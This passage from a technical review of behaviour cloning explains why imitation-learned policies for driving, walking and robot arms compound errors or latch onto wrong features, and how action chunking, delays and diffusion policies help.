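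Most human demonstrators belong in the last row because their choices vary. In the worst case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The extra loss is smaller if the demonstrator varies mainly between equally good actions.

Another problem is that log |Π| can be very large. A network with a million 16-bit weights has about 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, whose log is about 11 million, so the formula gives no useful guarantee until there are tens of millions of demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity give tighter bounds. For one family of linear policies with d features, Foster and colleagues get a distance of roughly d/n.

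The condition most likely to fail is that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. A weighted sum of 475 pixels' colours almost certainly cannot represent a human kart driver, and the Mario clone lacked the planner's access to the game's internal state. If even the best policy in Π is wrong in some states, recording more laps will not fix it, which fits what happened in both games. Foster and colleagues show that the horizon can then multiply the error again, depending on how the mismatch is measured. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner that cannot copy the demonstrator everywhere has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes do the most harm. According to a result cited in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), this kind of mismatch can limit what a learner gets from recordings even in a task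 with a single step.

Foster and colleagues satisfied the condition by design in their experiments, training expert networks and cloning each into a fresh network of the same shape. They scaled the reward so that its total stayed fixed as tasks got longer. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the clone's loss did not increase significantly with task length. It did increase in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. These results support the theorem but are weak evidence about clones of people.

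### When actions are continuous

A clone can exactly match a demonstrator who chooses between four buttons, but not one who chooses a steering angle, because 3.01 degrees is a different action from 3.00. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that n examples can be enough to reduce the numerical error to about 1/n while the chance of an exact match remains zero. The success of a clone with continuous actions therefore depends on whether small numerical errors grow.

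They study a deterministic demonstrator controlling a deterministic machine whose response to actions the learner does not know. The machine is *exponentially stable*, both by itself and under the demonstrator's control, which means that the effect of any nudge shrinks by a constant factor at each step. One would expect a clone's small errors to die out too. Instead, there are tasks on which a learner can achieve a prediction error of order n^(−s/k), yet every method that returns a simple policy has, in the worst case, a rollout error of at least order

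1.05^T × n^(−s/k)

until the error reaches a ceiling. Here k is the number of dimensions in the underlying prediction problem and s measures how smooth the function is. A simple policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning as well as cloning, so long as the method learns only from the recordings.

Over 100 steps, 1.05^T grows by a factor of about 131. If s = 2 and k = 4, the prediction error falls as 1/√n, so offsetting 100 extra steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

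The proof uses two machines, A and B, whose demonstrations look identical. Suppose the clone responds to a small error e in one quantity, such as the position of a joint, with an action a × e. For one choice of constants, the error at the next step is (1.5 + a)e on machine A and (a − 0.875)e on machine B. The demonstrator for A uses a = −1.5 and the demonstrator for B uses a = 0.875, so each removes the error in one step. But the demonstrations contain no such errors, so they give the learner no information about a. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error 19% larger at every step on both machines, so an error of one millimetre grows to nearly a metre after 40 steps. Any other value of a makes the error grow faster on one of the machines.

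Both machines would settle down if left alone. A settles because a second quantity damps the first, but a clone that copies the demonstrator's response to the second quantity cancels the damping. Imitating the demonstrator is therefore more dangerous than doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues trained clones on a simulated system of this kind and found that rollout error rose during training while held-out prediction error fell. They also found that random actions outperformed every learned policy.

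More complicated clones can avoid this exponential growth in error. One that alternated between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 would remove the error within two steps on either machine. Action chunking, in which a clone commits to several actions at a time, also avoided it in the experiments. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine is unstable without control, errors can double at every step whatever method the learner uses.

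Ordinary cloning can also avoid compounding error if the demonstrations spread out enough around the demonstrator's usual path and the demonstrator's control is stable. Its rollout error then grows only in proportion to T. This gives some theoretical support for Arentz's use of turbulence in the flight simulator.

The exponential result is compatible with the log-loss theorem, because the theorem's guarantee is useful only if the clone's runs overlap with the demonstrator's. If both policies are deterministic and the actions are continuous, the slightest difference in steering angle leaves no overlap, and the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum of 2. Choosing from a finite list that contains the demonstrator's exact policy would solve this, but there are infinitely many smooth ways to steer, and a finite set of demonstrations cannot single one out. The exponential result also describes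 worst cases. In the walking task of Foster and colleagues, which also had continuous actions, longer walks did not make the clone perform worse.

The two theorems therefore imply very different data requirements. For button presses, chess moves or words, a long task may need no more demonstrations than a short one if a good enough model is available. Steering angles and joint movements may need more demonstrations than anyone could realistically collect, so it may be better to change the clone or vary the demonstrations. Human steering falls between these cases, because people never repeat an angle exactly and their policies are spread over a range of actions.

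### Work since 2025

Engineers often avoid continuous actions by rounding them, as ALVINN did with its thirty steering directions. The clone can then match the demonstrator's choice exactly, but rounding adds a small error that might also compound. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the machine is stable and the demonstrator's rounded policy gives nearly the same probabilities in neighbouring states. A driver who always turns the wheel by an exact function of position fails the second condition after rounding, because at some position the choice jumps from one direction to the next. The condition can hold if the choice shifts gradually from mostly one direction to mostly the other, so human variability helps here, although it slows learning in the log-loss theorem.

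Other recent work examines why prediction error is a poor predictor of rollout performance. Zhang and colleagues construct two clones of the same demonstrator, and the one with much lower held-out error performs much worse in rollouts. It errs in directions where the demonstrator's states hardly vary, so the errors barely affect its held-out score, but its own actions push it further in those directions. Changing only the training algorithm, so that the network learned rarely varying inputs more evenly, improved rollouts across several tasks without consistently lowering held-out error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also proves that compounding can reach 2^T and finds that predicting actions from earlier states reduces it.

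In a robot arm, whether errors compound depends partly on how the motors are controlled. A clone usually outputs a target position, and a controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring with a damper. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the bound on the chance of failure depends on the prediction error multiplied by the amount the controller amplifies it. In the simplest case, with one joint and random errors of strength σ², the variance of the joint's position is σ²α/2β, where α is the stiffness of the spring and β is the damping, so halving the stiffness halves the variance. In earlier experiments that Seo cites, soft, heavily damped settings gave higher held-out error but more successful rollouts. Seo's analysis assumes that errors are independent from step to step, so it leaves out the persistent mistakes that a clone makes in unfamiliar states.

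DAgger also has an advantage again when the demonstrator makes random slips and the designer wants a clone without them. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a demonstrator who follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability η at each step. They prove that the number of recordings cloning needs to match the good policy can grow as 1/(1 − η)^T, the inverse of the chance that a run of T steps contains no slips. With η = 0.05 and T = 100, only about one run in 169 has no slips. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable demonstrator about the states it reaches itself, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with T. In tests on modular addition, and on school mathematics problems with a language model as the learner, asking clearly outperformed cloning when the demonstrator was noisy and roughly matched it otherwise.

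The exponential growth comes only from removing the slips. The log-loss bound applies directly to an estimate of the person's actual policy, slips included, if the candidate policies can represent that policy.

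## Self-driving models that predict well from the wrong features

A clone can also fail in ordinary situations because it bases its predictions on the wrong features. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same video. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the video with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well, because the one with it has learned to brake when the lamp is on.

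### Why the lamp improves prediction

A pedestrian in the road causes the driver to brake, which turns on the brake lamp. The lamp has no effect on the driver, but it predicts the driver's next action. Pedestrians take a few seconds to cross, so a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames. Ten pedestrians each spend 20 frames in the road, and the driver brakes in exactly those frames. In each frame, the lamp shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

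| Pedestrian in the road | Lamp | Frames | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 790 | Drives on |
| No | On | 10 | Drives on |
| Yes | Off | 10 | Brakes |
| Yes | On | 190 | Brakes |

The rule "brake when the lamp is on" is right in 980 frames, or 98%. The rule "brake for pedestrians" would be right every time, but a network has to detect the pedestrians in the image. If it does this correctly in 95% of frames, it predicts the driver's braking less accurately than the lamp rule does. The lamp rule also predicts better on held-out recordings of the same driver, because they have the same pattern.

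In a rollout, the lamp shows the clone's own braking. The lamp is off when the first pedestrian steps out, so the clone doesn't brake and the lamp stays off. The clone hits all ten pedestrians. The network that detects pedestrians occasionally misses one in a frame but brakes in the next.

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. In the recording, P(brake | lamp on) is 190/200, or 95%. P(brake | do(lamp on)) is the probability of braking if someone switches the lamp on at random moments. The driver ignores the lamp, so this equals the overall rate of braking, 20%. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the probabilities under all such interventions must have the right set of causes.

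They also tested whether statistics could find the causes from recordings alone, using the task of rocking a car out of a valley. The demonstrator's action depended on the car's position and speed, and the researchers added the previous action as an irrelevant third input. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the next action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 for the two real causes. A standard test measures how much information each input adds about the next action once the previous state and action are known. None of the three added more than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action already determine the car's position and speed.

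### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues ran the same comparison on five tasks: the car in the valley, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. Some clones could see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the clones reached near-zero held-out error, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower than the others despite having lower held-out loss.

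The same paper reprints results from Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower held-out loss than an otherwise identical network without it (0.83 against 0.99). But it scored lower for distance driven (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

### Choosing between sets of causes

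If a situation has n features and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2^n possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all. For each training example, they switch off a random subset of the features and include in the network's input which ones are off. The trained network can then act on any subset. For Pong, another network first compressed each image into 30 features, which gives about a billion candidate policies.

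The candidate subsets of features can be narrowed down in one of two ways. The first uses rollouts, in which the computer plays the game with one subset, records the total score, estimates how much each feature adds to the score, and tries more promising subsets. In the second, the demonstrator answers questions about the states where the candidates disagree most.

Rollouts identified the true causes in the valley task and Hopper within tens of runs. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number on the screen. Questions also identified the true causes in the valley task and Hopper, but did not work on the Atari games. They required far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the valley task and tens of thousands for Hopper.

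Both methods need features that separate causes from irrelevant inputs. When the researchers blended the three inputs of the valley task, the score fell from −137 to −145 with rollouts and from −140 to −165 with questions.

Asking the demonstrator questions is a better way to estimate a person's policy than running rollouts, because it selects the features that reproduce the demonstrator's answers rather than those that earn a high score. Both methods selected the same features for de Haan's well-trained programs, but they would select different ones for a person with a bad habit.

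### Cars that stay stopped

A single camera image doesn't show how fast a car is going, so designers often give a driving model the car's speed as an extra input. This can cause what *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) calls the *inertia problem*. In the demonstrations, a car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next. The clone learns to associate low speed with no throttle, so after it stops at a red light it may never start again.

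Codevilla and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They attributed a failure to inertia when the car ran out of time after standing still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, and clones trained on only 10 hours did best in most conditions. Their explanation is that most driving is routine, so extra hours add little variety.

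To fix this, they also train the image-processing network to predict the car's speed. This makes the network detect visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town and weather the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

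A car that is readier to move may also crash more. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021), an existing clone failed 40% of its CARLA trips by getting stuck (inertia) and 25% by colliding. A car that drove at constant speed never got stuck, but crashed on 71% of trips. Samsami and colleagues compressed a picture of the surrounding traffic into 128 features and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the demonstrator's speed, both of which described nearby cars. Their clone got stuck on 6% of trips and crashed on 14%.

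A version that used all 128 features did almost as well, with 4% and 18%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than finding the causes, probably from predicting speed separately from a picture of the traffic. Selecting the features helped more when the clone had to adapt to a new town from 100 examples, where total failures were 29% with selection and 38% without.

### Clones that repeat themselves

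A clone that sees several past frames can often infer the demonstrator's last action and predict that it will continue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when successive actions are similar and the history reveals the previous action. If a car waits at a red light and then pulls away, a clone that repeats the last action is right in every frame except the one where the light changes.

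One study tested whether clones controlling six simulated robots were copying earlier actions. Each clone saw the positions of the joints in two successive frames, but not their speeds. A separate network then predicted each action from the nine before it. For the robot Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 on the demonstrator's actions and 0.0011 on the clone's, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its earlier ones. The same was true of all six robots. Hiding the earlier frame prevents copying but also removes information about speed. The clone for HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored −38 with one frame and 820 with two.

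Their fix divides the clone into an encoder, which turns the frames into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from the code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The previous action resembles the correct next action, so erasing everything about it would also erase information the decoder needs. The adversary is therefore given the next action too, so that training doesn't push the encoder to remove what the two actions have in common. A further penalty limits how much information the code can carry.

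A simpler repair is to hide the past at random during training. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) used this kind of dropout in a model that drove a real car, hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples. The model also trained on artificial near-accidents, so its success doesn't show how much the dropout helped. Wen and colleagues tried dropout on their robots' earlier frame, and it did worse than plain cloning on five of the six. These are the average rewards on four of them:

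| Robot | Plain cloning | Dropout on the earlier frame | Adversary | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |

In Hopper, using the adversary without the information penalty raised held-out error about tenfold but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues had not yet obtained a significant improvement with clones that worked from camera images.

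*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes a fix for clones that learn from images. One network learns to group parts of the image that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong or the digits of the score. Training then hides whole groups from the clone at random, so it cannot depend on any one object. On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the average score rose from 73% of a human player's to 106%. The median rose only from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the average gain. In CARLA, success at trips with a single turn rose from 43% to 70%.

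### Same start, different destination

Most tests of these repairs use situations like those in the recordings, where continuing the previous motion is often right. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores rollouts in which the same start can lead to different destinations. Zhou, Shi and Li created its 9,096 scenes from 3,888 recorded by cars from the self-driving company Waymo, keeping the first second of motion and adding destinations that required a turn, a lane change or driving straight on.

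A leading motion-prediction model reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the larger set. This comparison exaggerates the copycat problem, because the model didn't receive the destination as an input, and nobody could guess it from one second of driving. Always choosing whichever of the model's six predicted paths came nearest to the destination gave a success rate of 31%. Adding reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input, raised this to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of scenes, and the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 9% to 27%.

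### When copying is the exact solution

In the pedestrian example, copying is a good rule but not the best one, because it is wrong in 20 frames. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the best possible rule includes copying an input.

A large, fixed model controls a robot, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. A small network learns a correction to add to the large model's action. Its training target is the person's action minus the large model's action. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can produce the subtracted term by negating that input. It then has to learn the person's whole action from only a few takeovers.

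Suppose that in a new scene the large model would correctly move the gripper 20 mm, but the small network wrongly estimates that the person would move it 15 mm. The correction is 15 − 20 = −5 mm, so the gripper moves 20 − 5 = 15 mm, which is the small network's estimate whatever the large model outputs.

Adding the large model's action to the output of any correction rule gives a rule that clones the person directly, with the same error on every example. Subtracting the action reverses this, so the two learning problems have the same solutions however much data there is. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 40% with a correction network that received its action as input, and 95% with one that did not.

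More data would still reduce the harm, because a network trained on enough takeovers could clone the person well. But by the theorem, more data will not make the network learn a small correction instead of a whole policy. Leaving out the large model's action is also not a complete safeguard in principle. The small network sees the same images and robot state that the action is computed from, so a powerful enough network could reconstruct it.

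### Causal confusion or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the earlier cases are really about distribution shift, made worse by feedback, and not about causality. The clone brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, and it brakes again.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the clone's input includes every relevant variable. In the table of frames above, the lamp makes no difference to what the driver does once we know whether there is a pedestrian. A network that recognised pedestrians perfectly would learn this from the 20 frames in which the lamp's state does not match the pedestrian's presence. More generally, they say that cloning finds the right policy if everything relevant is observed, the data are unlimited and the demonstrations cover every situation. On this account, clones copy because they have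 too little data or because the model cannot represent the demonstrator's policy.

Spencer and colleagues support this by cloning trained programs on seven standard tasks, with 25 demonstrations each. Plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the demonstrator scored 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the demonstrator scored 4,487. These versions of the tasks did not include the previous action as an input. Spencer and colleagues add that they got reasonable results when they repeated de Haan's experiments with better training and different models.

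One proposed fix is to run the clone in a simulator, see which states it reaches, and give recorded frames from those states more weight. The clone that relies on the lamp would meet a pedestrian while the lamp is off in 200 of 1,000 frames, compared with 10 of 1,000 for the driver, so each of those recorded frames would count 20 times. On the reweighted recording, the lamp rule is right 80% of the time and the imperfect pedestrian detector 95%. The method works without questioning the driver again, but only if the driver visited those states at least occasionally.

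The two accounts differ on whether enough data would solve the problem, and the answer depends on whether the demonstrator knows something the clone cannot observe. Suppose the driver also brakes for sirens, and the recording has no sound. The lamp then carries information about the siren, so the best predictor would use it even with unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues accept de Haan's explanation in such cases. These cases are probably common with human demonstrators, who hear, remember and intend things that no camera records.

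Codevilla's finding that inertia failures increased with more data seems to be evidence against Spencer's account, but it isn't conclusive, because the extra data added little variety and the demonstrator had access to exact positions that the clone could not see.

### Reading a person's features from a clone

More than one set of features can often explain the same demonstrations. In the pedestrian example, someone who examined the best-fitting clone would conclude that the driver watches the dashboard. The features a clone learns can even depend on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two identical networks on the same 10 hours of driving, changing only the random seed. One often drove into the car in front, and the other often stopped for no reason.

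One can test whether a clone uses a feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether the clone's actions change. *Object-Aware Regularization* did this by covering the score in Pong. A clone trained with the score visible played poorly without it, while one trained with the score covered played well either way. This test reveals only the clone's features, φ_R. Learning about the person's features, φ_H, requires the same experiment on the person, for example by switching on the lamp in a driving simulator when the road is clear.

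That experiment is still needed after the repairs, because each repair builds in an assumption about which features matter. Dropping objects at random pushes a clone to use everything on the screen, whereas people ignore most of what they see. Adversarial training treats the previous action as irrelevant, which was correct for Wen's demonstrators because they were programs that chose each action from the current state. But the pole-balancer Andrej Zalar's previous push seems to have influenced his next one, and adversarial training would have pushed his clone to ignore that influence.

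## Robot arms trained on small sets of demonstrations

Many of the demonstrators in the driving and walking experiments were programs, but robot arms usually learn from people who steer them by remote control, so every demonstration takes a person's time. Libero, a standard set of 130 simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, supplies 50 human demonstrations for each task. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes what was the largest open collection of such demonstrations when it appeared in June 2026. The collection holds over 130,000 demonstrations across 195 tasks, an average of about 670 per task.

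### How human demonstrations differ from scripted ones

Researchers often test cloning on demonstrations from a program, because a program can produce any number of them. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest that human demonstrations differ from these in three ways:

- People keep to a narrow band of states. Someone moving a block follows a smooth path and rarely strays from it. A typical script adds random noise to its actions, which scatters the arm over the surrounding states, much as turbulence did for the flight clones.
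- People act on what they saw or planned a moment earlier, so their successive actions are closely related.
- People do the same job in several ways. They grip a block from different sides, for example.

Park and Levine offer this list as a hypothesis. They support it partly by comparing recorded actions. Unlike people, the older scripts tend to drive the joints at full speed or spread their actions evenly over the range.

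Demonstrations also depend on what the demonstrator knows. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hid some of the task's information from their demonstrators, who then had to explore. Clones of these people generalised better than clones of fully informed demonstrators. A clone therefore estimates how a person acts given what they knew at the time, and the same person might produce quite different data with more information.

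Demonstrators also vary in skill. The 2021 collection robomimic, still a common test, includes 300 demonstrations of putting a can in a bin. They come from six operators, two labelled "better", two "okay" and two "worse".

### Two good actions and one bad average

A clone trained on squared error predicts the average action, so it steers straight at an obstacle that people pass on either side. Diffusion and flow policies avoid this by learning to turn random noise into an action.

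Flow policies are easier to describe. Let −1 be a swerve to the left and +1 a swerve to the right, and suppose the demonstrator chooses each half the time. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a demonstrated action a and a random number z from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Pick a time τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x = (1 − τ)z + τa. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action.
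3. Train the network to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, given x, τ and the state.

To act, the clone draws a new z and follows the predicted directions in small steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

The network still minimises squared error, so it predicts an average, but only over the mixtures that pass through the same x at the same τ. The odds that such a mixture came from a right swerve are exp(2xτ/(1 − τ)²) to one. For x = 0.3, the probability of a right swerve is 50% at τ = 0, 77% at τ = 0.5 and over 99.99% at τ = 0.8, so the predicted direction points increasingly towards +1 as τ grows. Noise that starts to the right of zero ends at +1 and noise to the left ends at −1, so the clone swerves each way half the time, as the demonstrator did.

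A diffusion policy also starts from noise and removes it step by step, usually by predicting the noise that was mixed in.

A clone that samples its actions with fresh noise at every step may start left, switch to the right and switch back, which is known as mode bouncing. To reduce this, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation*, sort the demonstrated movements into a few rough types. One network picks the most probable type, and a second fills in the details. Their method averaged 72% success over 18 simulated tasks, against 51% for the best earlier methods they tested. But it drops the person's less common choices, so as an estimate of that person it has the same fault as Michie's clean-up effect.

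It's also unclear how much of the success of diffusion and flow policies comes from their ability to represent several good actions in the same state. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested these policies on 28 benchmarks and rejected several popular explanations for their advantage over plain regression. They attribute the advantage mainly to combining added noise with computing the action in several supervised steps. Lazzati and colleagues note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that diffusion policies rarely produce distinctly different actions in the same state, and that their own did not. So a diffusion clone that always passes an obstacle on the left is weak evidence that the demonstrator always did.

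### Actions from half a second ago

Action chunking reduces bouncing because the clone predicts several actions at once and carries out some or all of them before its next observation. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy introduced it to robotics in its current form in 2023, and nearly every large robot policy since then has used it. In ACT's experiments, a clone that chose one action at a time failed completely.

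To explain why it helps, Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion clones to predict chunks of 20 actions from Libero camera images. They then measured how well observations of different ages predicted the person's action in held-out demonstrations. Observations ten steps (half a second) old predicted it best, and all past observations less than 18 steps old did better than the current one.

If people chose each action from the current scene alone, an older image could not contain more information about the action than the current one. With only 50 demonstrations, an older image might still be easier to learn from, so the result doesn't measure reaction time exactly. But it is consistent with the flight researchers' 1992 method of pairing each control movement with the state a fixed time before it.

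Pauses are another reason to use earlier frames. In one Libero task, the demonstrator lowers the arm to a drawer handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. Suppose the stop always lasts ten steps. Eleven frames then look alike, and the demonstrator waits in ten of them and pulls in one. A clone that acts on the current frame pulls with probability 1/11 at each step. It pulls immediately 9% of the time, and 15% of the time it is still waiting after 20 steps. A clone that acts on the frame from ten steps earlier avoids this problem, because that frame shows the arm still approaching throughout the wait and first shows it stationary when it is time to pull.

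Lazzati and colleagues then ran clones that choose a single action at every step but base it on an old observation. This table gives success rates in percent, using the best delay or chunk length for each row:

| Tasks | Current observation | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
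| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better. On robomimic, it recovers only part of chunking's benefit, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that the rest is similar to the benefit of an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are combined. A clone trained on chunks of 20 actions learns to predict each action separately from the current observation and from each of the 19 before it, so it contains 20 predictors that use different observations and make different mistakes.

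They tested this by picking the age of the observation at random at every step. The resulting clone never carries out a chunk, but it performed nearly as well as chunking on every task set. Averaging the predictions did much worse on Tool Hang, succeeding 42% of the time compared with 72% for random picks. A real ensemble of clones, each trained from different random starting weights, did better still.

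The same ranking held on a real robot arm that learned three tasks, such as taking bread out of a toaster, from 50 demonstrations each. But all these experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps a second, and delayed clones could not match chunking at 50 or 60. Lazzati and colleagues suspect this is because people update visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, so many consecutive recorded actions belong to a single human decision.

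### How looking back slows the growth of errors

Let d be the distance between the robot's state and the state the demonstrator would be in, and let ε be the clone's prediction error. Lazzati and colleagues assume that a change in the state or the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and that the same limit applies to how much a change in the state changes each policy's action.

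If the current state is off by d, a clone that acts on it chooses an action that is wrong by up to d + ε. The next state is then off by up to d + (d + ε), or roughly 2d. Doubling at every step gives an error of order 2^T × ε after T steps, and their first theorem shows that the loss of reward can grow that fast.

A clone that commits to k actions bases all of them on the state at the start of the chunk. Each action is wrong by up to d + ε, so after k steps the state is off by about (k + 1)d + kε. The error grows by a factor of k + 1 every k steps instead of 2^k, which leads to the second theorem's bound of order

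(k + 1)^(T/k) × ε

The same bound holds for a clone that acts on observations k steps old, because its errors were smaller k steps ago. The benefit here therefore doesn't come from making fewer decisions.

For T = 100, the factor is about 10³⁰ for the ordinary clone, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. These worst-case factors are far too pessimistic to predict how a real arm behaves. If each action is a target position that the arm reaches almost at once, the loss grows only as εT² for the ordinary clone, as in the kart-racing bound, and as εT²/k for the clones with k = 10 and k = 50.

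The theorem requires ε to stay small even when the clone predicts k steps ahead. The Libero measurements suggest this is realistic for half a second of human movement. It would not hold if a cup slipped from the gripper, because a clone with a ten-step delay would not respond to the slip for half a second.

### Human timing or compounding error?

Chunking could help because people's actions depend on the past or because it limits compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* separates these two explanations by changing the demonstrator. In one simulated task, an arm has to pick up a table leg, insert it into a table top and screw it in. The clones took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions the arm carried out before the clone predicted again from new frames.

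Clones trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out an intermediate number of actions before looking again. Clones did best looking again after every action when the demonstrations came from a script that chose its actions using only the two frames the clone also saw. When the researchers gave the script some human habits, such as hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg, an intermediate number was best again. Clones that looked again too often would hover over the leg and line it up repeatedly without ever grasping it.

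Compounding error mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the simple script did best when it carried out four actions at a time. Above 200 demonstrations, more data made little difference to the best number of actions to carry out at a time. For the clone of the script with human habits, three rounds of corrections from the demonstrator didn't noticeably change that number, probably because the corrections contained the same habits.

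Other evidence suggests that compounding error explains more of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrator relied on the past and how much chunking helped on that task. Park and Levine had a script make a new plan at every step, which removes any dependence on earlier plans, and the advantage of chunking shrank but did not disappear. Compounding error and the demonstrator's reliance on the past both seem to contribute, and their relative importance depends on the task and the amount of data.

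If people's actions depend on what happened earlier, a clone can be given more past frames as input. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, clones given 16 or 20 frames did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best of these clones succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best clone given two frames. The same was true of a real two-armed robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle.

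Park and Levine got the opposite result. Their clones with a longer history predicted the demonstrations better but succeeded less often, even with unlimited data. They suggest causal confusion as one possible reason, since such a clone can just continue its previous action. The table-leg clones were partly protected against this because they processed recent and older frames with separate networks, and training dropped the recent frames' features 30% of the time.

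### Success without better predictions

Collecting millions of human demonstrations is too expensive, so Park and Levine wrote scripts that imitate the three properties of human demonstrations. Their benchmark, OCBench, has 28 simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks or moving the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The scripts pick random waypoints and join them with smooth curves. They vary the speed, grip and strategy, and sometimes make mistakes and recover. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a clone never runs out of new demonstrations to train on.

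The scripts reproduced several problems researchers had noticed with human data. Clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited data. On some simple tasks, performance kept improving as networks grew to about 500 million parameters, even though the clones received exact positions instead of images. Far smaller networks were enough on older scripted benchmarks.

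On one task with 30,000 demonstrations and another with 10,000, held-out loss reached a minimum and then rose steadily, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but the success rate generally kept improving or held steady. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss, as textbooks recommend, would have produced a robot that performed much worse.

Larger samples could also make clones slightly worse. On one task, clones trained on 10,000 demonstrations did better than clones trained on 50,000. On another, 10,000 did better than 30,000. Both differences were statistically significant, and each comparison used four independently drawn data sets of each size.

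Codevilla and colleagues found that extra driving data made their clones worse, and blamed the data's lack of variety. A difference in the kind of data cannot explain the effect in OCBench, because its small and large samples come from the same distribution. Networks four times larger showed the same effect, so limited capacity alone does not explain it either.

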